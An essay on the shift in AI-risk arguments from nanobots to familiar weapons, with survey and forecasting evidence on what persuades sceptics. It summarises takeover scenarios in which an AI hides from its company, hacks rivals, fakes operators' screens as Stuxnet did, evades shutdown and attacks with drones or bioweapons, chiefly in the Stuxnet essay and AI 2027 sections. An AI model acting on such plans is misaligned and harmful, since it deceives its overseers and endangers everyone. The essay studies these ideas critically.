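*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 April 2023, rejects the nanotechnology story outright. It appeared six days after Yudkowsky's op-ed in TIME and nearly three months before Torres's article on nanobots. The essay responds to sceptics such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the science writer Michael Shermer, who doubted that a computer program could end the human race. It sums up their attitude as "Just turn the computer off, bro".

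Believers often answered this with "magical" technologies, such as nanotechnology that hired humans help to start by mixing proteins. The author thought this was probably the wrong answer, because modest improvements in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots would be enough. The title refers to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz while feeding its technicians false readings. The story has five stages:

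1. An AI company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't understand. The adviser persuades the company to keep it secret and rewards it with a steady supply of technical advances.
2. The adviser secretly hacks rival companies, in China as well as the United States, and installs copies of itself in their best systems. Alternatively, the rivals' AIs make a deal with it.
3. It gets permission to build useful robots. Within a few years the great powers depend on them for their economies and armies, perhaps because the AI has engineered a war that punishes anyone who automates slowly.
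4. It fakes what human experts see on their screens, as Stuxnet did.
5. It attacks with military drones, a virus from an automated laboratory, or household robots with kitchen knives.

The author considered the third stage the hard part because an AI that killed its workers too early would be left with an economy that had stopped. Yudkowsky's nanobots would have solved this problem by building whatever the AI needed. In this scenario, ordinary robots solve it, but doing so takes years and requires people's cooperation.

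None of this refutes the nanobot story, which Yudkowsky had offered only as a minimum. One reader classed the new story as "exploratory engineering", a sketch of what is possible that may rest on assumptions nobody expects to come true, and someone replied in agreement. Drexler's work and Yudkowsky's use of it are also exploratory engineering. The drone story requires readers to believe much less about chemistry, but considerably more about how long governments could fail to notice that one AI was running every major laboratory.

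It also gives opponents something to defend. A critic in the comments said that the essay "concedes the entire argument" for regulating what people do with AI instead of how intelligent it is. The critic argued that the AI can't complete the last stage if humans keep control of the robot factories, drones and virus laboratories. The critic accepted that an AI might be persuasive enough to get around this, but said that advocates would have to show that separately. This is a good objection to a story about familiar weapons, because people know where many of those weapons are.

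Another commenter wanted even plainer examples, such as AIs that disrupt food production and deliveries until most people starve. The commenter thought detailed stories about nanobots, viruses and psychological warfare might "further alienate" people who already doubted the danger. By that reasoning, switching from nanobots to viruses wouldn't have helped much.

### Lawsen's order of embarrassment

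In *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* (2023), Alex Lawsen ranked five catastrophes by how embarrassed humanity ought to be if it failed to prevent them. He included only scenarios that could kill at least 90% of people. He wrote the piece partly for people choosing which safety problems to work on.

| Scenario, most embarrassing first | What goes wrong | How people come to harm |
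|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a predictive model | A terrorist gets scientific help from an AI | An attack that Lawsen chose not to describe |
| A model playing a dangerous character | An AI imitates an angry or villainous human | Cyberattacks, blackmail, election interference, or persuading people to commit terrorism |
| Failure of oversight | AIs that look good in the short term run much of society | Lost farmland, water or oxygen, or many systems failing together after a shock |
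| Deceptive alignment | An AI behaves well until nobody can stop it | Violence, or the loss of resources such as land for growing food |
| Sudden self-improvement | An AI's abilities outrun safety work almost overnight | Much the same as in the previous scenario |

The third scenario draws on Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Lawsen pointed out that it contains "no nanobot factories, or diamondoid bacteria". Without a weapon that kills everyone at once, a writer has to explain why people wouldn't turn the faulty systems off in time. Lawsen thought events would move too fast, society would depend on AI as heavily as it now depends on fossil fuels or the internet, and people would struggle to tell whether anything was wrong.

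Lawsen mentioned nanobots to distinguish his scenario from stories about a sudden betrayal, and he didn't mock them. His fourth scenario is such a story, and in it he expected everyone to die within seconds or months of realising they had lost control. He didn't know whether the AI would use violence. He named familiar means for some of the catastrophes in his post and left the means open for others.

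Lawsen withheld the details of the first scenario because he thought they were "on-net harmful to discuss further", a reason unrelated to ridicule. A writer can safely describe diamondoid bacteria because no reader can make them, but a convincing account of an engineered plague might help somebody cause one. Advocates who switch to more realistic weapons therefore have a reason to say less about how those weapons work.

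### Plagues, bombs and a doomsday cult

The main scenario in a 2025 talk by Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, doesn't require a misaligned AI. In it, a superintelligence complies when a member of a doomsday cult asks for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, passes between people without symptoms and resists known vaccines.

Nielsen considered several objections to this story. One was that developers can train an AI to refuse, but he cited work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nobody knows whether such a virus is possible, though each of its properties already exists in a separate virus. As an example of people who might want one, Nielsen described Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s.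 It had more than 10,000 recruits and, according to one historian, enough sarin nerve agent to kill over four million people.

Nielsen thought the strongest objection was that governments would respond by screening orders for genetic material, policing dangerous equipment and using AI themselves. He accepted that this approach had usually worked and would keep working for a while, but he doubted that institutions could keep up once AI made discoveries much faster than before.

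Nielsen called a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin" and suggested two more candidates. One was an easy way to make nuclear weapons, which might lead to a much larger war. The other was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, and many researchers working towards mirror life have publicly stopped.

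Like Yudkowsky's machines, mirror bacteria are microscopic and copy themselves, nobody has built one, and they might spread through the living world without effective resistance. A writer who wants an example with those features no longer needs to defend Drexler's chemistry, because biologists have warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria. This new research provided a more respectable example, regardless of whether the old one had been ridiculed.

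Nielsen moved the emphasis away from AIs that escape control partly because, he said, many people find that idea implausible and then "mistakenly dismiss" the whole danger. He didn't discuss nanobots. He also thought the basic problem was the power that superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever used it, and that work on keeping AIs obedient could make matters worse by speeding up their development.

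His scenario can't replace the nanobot story as an account of AI takeover, because a person starts the attack. It explains how AI could lead to everyone's death, but not how an AI could defeat us. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the talk thought he had neglected the second question. The commenter suggested that ordinary robots might suffice if AIs controlled enough of them and agreed to cut off what people need to live.

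Researchers at RAND, an American organisation that advises governments, examined some of the same weapons more sceptically. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and the deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They picked dangers that people already commonly regard as threats to human existence, then asked what AI could add. They concluded that extinction by any of these routes would be extremely difficult to cause, but they couldn't rule it out.

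To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, gain control of important physical systems, deceive people for long enough, and keep itself running after they were gone. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, whom the AI would have to find. But those scattered survivors could hardly take back control of the world, so the study's reasons for doubting extinction are weaker reasons to doubt a takeover.

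The RAND study shows that the mix of scenarios can also change when people with backgrounds in security and defence join the discussion and start from the dangers they already know. The researchers weren't advocates who had given up an older example.

### Where the nanobots went in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended nanotechnology against titotal in 2023, published the scenario *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. 80,000 Hours estimated that about a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. The story has two endings, and humanity dies in the one where an American company called OpenBrain refuses to slow down.

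OpenBrain's AI has nearly complete control of the company's computers by mid-2028. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same claim about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones in which AIs direct human workers in building robot factories, and by the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the armies have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. The two AIs then arrange a false peace and merge their interests in a successor called Consensus-1.

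In the race ending of AI 2027, an AI called Consensus-1 attacks humanity in mid-2030. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

*AI 2027* mentions nanobots only in a list of "emerging technology" for 2030. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, drew attention to the list in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), and Kokotajlo quoted his remark without disputing it. The nanobots arrive at about the time of the killing but have no part in it. By 2030 the AIs have already taken over through lobbying, weapons contracts and factories, which fits what Kokotajlo had told titotal, that he had never assumed AIs would build nanotechnology before taking over.

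The weapon is still similar to the one in *AGI Ruin*, despite its different label. In both scenarios, a hidden agent gets into nearly everybody's body before it kills them, though here a chemical spray sets it off instead of a timer. The agent is now biological, which makes it easier to accept, but the attack still follows an almost equally neat schedule.

In a note on persuasion, the authors explained that they had avoided claiming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything, because such claims "naturally engender skepticism". Their AI wins people over with office politics and ordinary lobbying instead. They also said they weren't sure such persuasion was possible, which gave them a second reason to leave it out. They gave no similar explanation for the minor role of nanobots.

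They also didn't expect warning about familiar dangers to protect anyone from mockery. In their scenario, people in 2027 discount warnings about the AI because they remember "fear-mongering" about bioweapons and stock market crashes that never came. By mid-2028, AI safety advocates are "the butt of jokes".

Buterin also found the plague unconvincing, but he treated it as a technical problem rather than ridiculing it. He estimated that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they were infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening their immune systems could cut it by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would bring that number to one or less and the outbreak would die out. Buterin's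 rougher range was 10 to 20, and measles would still spread after a tenfold cut.

He then used the nanobots as an argument against the scenario. If technology has advanced far enough to produce them by 2030, he argued, the leading AI can't be the only one to benefit, and the world's second-best AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. His response is more useful than ridicule because he takes the exotic technology seriously and considers who else would have it.

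Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including a plague. But in his story, no capable AI is on humanity's side to prepare the defences. He thought that even a friendly AI would probably be unable to overcome a six-month disadvantage. Tom Davidson, who also took part in the discussion, disagreed, arguing that building things in the physical world can take years, so six months might matter little.

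Kokotajlo also said that he expected real events to be "a lot less... clean". He and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short, which explains some of its neatness. The need to keep a scenario short can also affect which weapon it uses.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

By contrast, the Center for AI Safety named no weapon that an AI might use in its one-sentence statement of May 2023, which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained in an introduction that experts could find it hard to voice their concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might make this easier and show how many of them shared it. A statement that names no weapon can also attract signatures from people who would disagree about any specific one.

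Advocates who leave out the mechanism usually defend this with the chess comparison Yudkowsky made on Bankless. Chess ratings give a player's expected score without any prediction of the moves. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives about 99%.

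But it depends on past games. Players earn their ratings from those games, and statisticians can check the predictions against thousands of results. There are no past contests between a superintelligence and humanity from which to calculate a rating.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* offers historical examples. The Spanish conquistadors beat the Aztecs with steel, gunpowder and disease resistance, and humans have killed about 80% of chimpanzees in a century, mostly by hunting them, destroying their habitat and spreading disease. In both cases the winners did nothing that looks like magic. These examples make the general claim more believable, but they were chosen because the stronger side won. A fairer record would include the Vietnam War, in which the United States had far better technology and still failed.

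The same essay accuses sceptics who demand a specific scenario of "putting the human state on a pedestal", as people once did with the human brain when they doubted that a machine could pass for a person in conversation. A commenter defended Aaronson from this charge, arguing that he had asked how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in particular would kill everyone, which is a reasonable question about a system that may not be vastly superhuman.

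Buterin's critique drew a similar defence. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied that a superintelligence's method would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". If so, refuting the plague tells us little. Another commenter suspected that every argument about mechanisms was really an argument about how much smarter than humans an AI could be. That describes the disagreement quite well, since people who imagine an AI as a brilliant colleague want to know how it would get access to a laboratory, but the answer doesn't matter to those who imagine a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's.

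The main weakness of an unstated mechanism is that it is hard to test. A chemist could refute a claim about diamondoid by checking the bonds, and a claim about pandemics could fail if Buterin's filters work. But refuting any particular plan doesn't refute the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar complaint about the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, even though it tells a detailed story.

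Defenders can answer that parts of the claim are testable before anyone builds a superintelligence. Researchers can measure whether AI systems outperform experts at hacking, persuasion and laboratory planning, and whether they deceive the people who supervise them. If the systems stopped improving at these things, the general claim would become less likely. The opposite claim, that humans would keep control of a superintelligence, also can't be fully tested without building one.

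Nielsen compared the debate to early arguments about climate change, when the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions from simple models. Better models and decades of measurement eventually settled that dispute. He admitted that AI poses an extra difficulty, since a superintelligence might do something decisive that nobody can foresee. This is the chess argument again, and it means better evidence may narrow the disagreement without ending it, though people can at least build a specific defence against a named mechanism.

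### Other reasons for the new examples

Covid-19 made engineered disease an easier example to use, because readers in 2023 already knew how an infection could stop the world's economy. Nielsen based one of his virus's properties on Covid-19, Lawsen listed the pandemic among the shocks that might make many AI systems fail together, and Buterin compared his defences with the pandemic's vaccines. But the pandemic can't have started the move away from nanobots on its own, since Christiano's scenario of AI-run companies and armies dates from 2019.

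Evidence about AI's abilities had a similar effect. Nielsen could cite an experiment on pandemic agents that used an existing model, while a writer in 2008 could only imagine an AI that understood proteins. No comparable experiment shows an AI making progress towards a self-copying diamondoid machine. Anyone who wants to argue from measurements will therefore talk about biology and hacking, even if they think nanotechnology is the greater danger in the long run. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations, which gave advocates a real example of hacking to cite. These incidents came too late to influence the scenarios from 2023 to 2025.

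Writers who address governments have another reason to prefer familiar dangers. Governments already have departments for pandemics, nuclear weapons and computer security, and a warning that fits one of them is easier to act on. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment backed by about thirty governments and international bodies, discusses cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as ways people could misuse AI, and treats loss of control as a separate risk. An official can address the misuse risks without accepting that loss of control is a danger.

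Policy proposals may not need to specify a weapon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. An official can support all three without deciding whether an AI would attack with a virus, a drone or a nanobot.

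## Do familiar weapons persuade doubters better than nanobots?

No known study has compared nanobots with pathogens, drones or hacking as ways of persuading people that AI is dangerous. Advocates who prefer familiar weapons have relied on their own sense of the audience, as Ricón did when he wrote that science-fiction elements put readers off. The nearest evidence suggests that changing the weapon would do little to persuade well-informed sceptics, because they doubt that any weapon would kill everyone this century.

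Researchers have hardly studied the wider question either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, noted a lack of data on which arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, found comparatively little earlier work on how hearing the arguments changes people's minds.

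### Which arguments raise people's estimates

AI Impacts has come closest to a direct comparison. In August 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The next month, their *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reported the reactions of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away most of its power, read one argument, rated it from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it.

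The "catastrophic tools" argument came closest to naming a weapon. The argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will speed up their development and make them available to more people. It was among the three that raised estimates most, and arguments in which AI systems take control ranked lower. This fits Nielsen's impression that many people find it implausible that an AI would escape control. But the dangerous technology could be a virus or a nanobot, so the result doesn't show which example is more persuasive.

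The poll was also small and informal. Only about 45 people saw each argument. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. One person gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

People who call a scenario convincing may not have become any more worried. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot experiment in which 79% of participants said they felt more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, but their answers may not reflect a real change in concern either.

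Larger tests compare themes rather than weapons. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Replacing nanobots with a pandemic might help readers make that connection, since they remember Covid-19, but it doesn't address the other two problems.

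Small changes to a message can still matter. The consultancy Engagious reported in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them. The message that replaced it, "AI is dehumanizing", did much better. The choice of weapon could make a similar difference, but nobody has measured it.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an experiment led by Tabi Ward, compared stories that followed an individual victim with stories that gave statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, and those with a victim raised it slightly more (an effect of 0.06, with a standard error of 0.03), apparently because readers found them more vivid. Stories in which nearly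 everyone dies at once, whether from nanobots or a plague, lack this advantage.

None of Ward's stories was about an AI takeover. A LessWrong reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the finding would apply to extinction scenarios, because making those too specific seemed to backfire. This was only the reader's impression, but many advocates seem to share it.

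### What well-informed sceptics doubt

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked sceptics for their reasons in much more depth. It ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

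The institute then brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two groups' eight-week debate in the spring of 2023 over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

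One of their four main disagreements was over whether killing everyone would remain very hard. The sceptics thought nuclear weapons and biotechnology probably couldn't do it, and that AI was unlikely to develop advanced nanotechnology in time. An advocate who swaps nanobots for an engineered virus avoids the objection about timing, but these sceptics would expect the virus to leave survivors.

Two sceptics gave examples of people who might survive. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea, and the other mentioned the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. A third sceptic thought all-out nuclear war was unlikely to kill 99.99% of humanity but highly likely to kill 60%, and thought much the same of an engineered virus or a chemical weapon.

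The worried participants' answers relied partly on existing technology. One described an AI that breaks into computers, copies itself, and then either makes bioweapons in laboratories that take orders online or tricks people into sending it pathogens. Another said that a superintelligence would think of strategies that no human could. The sceptics had also begun by reading a series of Karnofsky's blog posts, and they spent a median of 80 hours on the project. Their views barely changed, despite plenty of exposure to arguments that don't depend on diamondoid bacteria.

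No separate group heard only about nanobots, so the study can't show whether familiar weapons are more persuasive. Nanobots might have persuaded the sceptics even less. The result still counts against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard a sensible version of the scenario. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, but that may be because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

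Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds. The table gives the median sceptic's answers.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance of it happening | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
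| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

These are rough guesses, and only seven sceptics answered each of the first two questions. But the second row shows that a credible extinction technology would roughly quadruple the sceptics' estimate, though it would still be below 1%. The median worried participant gave 25% whether or not such a technology was on the way. Advocates may underestimate how much a believable weapon matters to sceptics because it makes so little difference to their own view.

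The sceptics generally gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. The AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 demonstrated hacking, but the evaluators' question in the table requires considerably more than that. The sceptics may also need to revise their timelines. In 2022 superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Solving mathematics problems is very different from manufacturing anything, but the forecasting error weakens "not by 2100" as a reason for dismissing nanotechnology.

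Changing the predicted outcome raised sceptics' estimates more than changing the weapon is likely to. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, instead of causing an existential catastrophe, the median sceptic's estimate rose to 1%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead to very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Familiar weapons are more useful to an advocate who predicts a takeover or mass deaths than to one who predicts that nobody will survive.

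The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists a question for future research: whether participants' different stories of how AI goes wrong affect their forecasts.

### How an added detail can raise belief

Added detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely. A flood caused by an earthquake can't be more probable than a flood from any cause, because floods from any cause include those caused by earthquakes. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) found that people often rate the more specific event as more probable.

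They asked some people how likely an outcome was to happen in 1983, and others how likely the same outcome was to happen along with a cause. The flood question went to 245 students, and the other two went to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high guesses can't dominate.

| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
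|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The invasion of Poland made the break in relations seem more than three times as likely, even to people who forecast for a living.

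Nobody in these groups saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The longer version also reminded people that an earthquake could cause a flood, and those who read the short version may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of it. A story about how an AI could attack might likewise help readers who underestimate the risk because they haven't thought of a way it could happen. Torres had asked for this kind of explanation, and it would be unfair to call every one a trick.

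Only some details make a scenario seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a motive or cause tends to do so when it explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to people otherwise. In one problem, they described a convicted smuggler under police investigation. People thought it likelier that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed one for any reason.

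If the same conditions apply to stories about AI, nanobots do well on two of them, since they would explain how everyone could die and few people would think of them unprompted. They fail the remaining condition for anyone who finds them unreal, as Carlsmith did. An engineered virus seems likelier in itself, but since Covid-19 most readers would think of it without help, and the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study didn't accept that it would kill everyone. Familiar weapons therefore do have an advantage, but a smaller one than it first appears.

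Yudkowsky knew this research and used the Poland question in *Burdensome Details* to warn about futurists who produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could reasonably show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on its probability, which is close to how Yudkowsky used the nanobots. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probability. A listener can easily mistake a scenario meant to show feasibility for a claim about likelihood, particularly if the speaker also says that everyone will die.

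### Specific stories are easier to attack

A detailed story also has more places where it can fail. Suppose it has five steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. A reader may find each step believable, but the chance that all five work is only about 33%. Several sceptics in the 2023 discussions similarly argued that extinction would need many separate things to go wrong.

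Sceptics can also object when an advocate leaves the steps out. When the worried participants summarised the sceptics' best arguments, one listed the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying". Another wrote that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast", so an advocate who supplies a concrete story still faces an objection.

AI Impacts found by accident that counterarguments can make an argument less persuasive. In its first poll, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. Estimates fell in 21 of 40 responses, rose in 7 and stayed the same in 12, though people often said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. Forty responses are too few to show the size of the effect. The arguments were general and named no weapon, so being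 vague didn't protect them from objections.

Naming a specific weapon gives critics more to object to, as happened with diamondoid and the plague in *AI 2027*. A familiar threat such as disease may be easier to dispute, because people already know some defences against it. Familiarity doesn't prevent jokes either, as the reception of Sable's virus showed.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving sceptics the same takeover story with only the weapon changed: nanobots for some, a virus or drones for others, and no stated weapon for the rest. Half of each group would then read a rebuttal or a joke, and everyone would estimate the risk again. If 20% of readers raised their estimate after one version and 25% after another, researchers would need about 1,100 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
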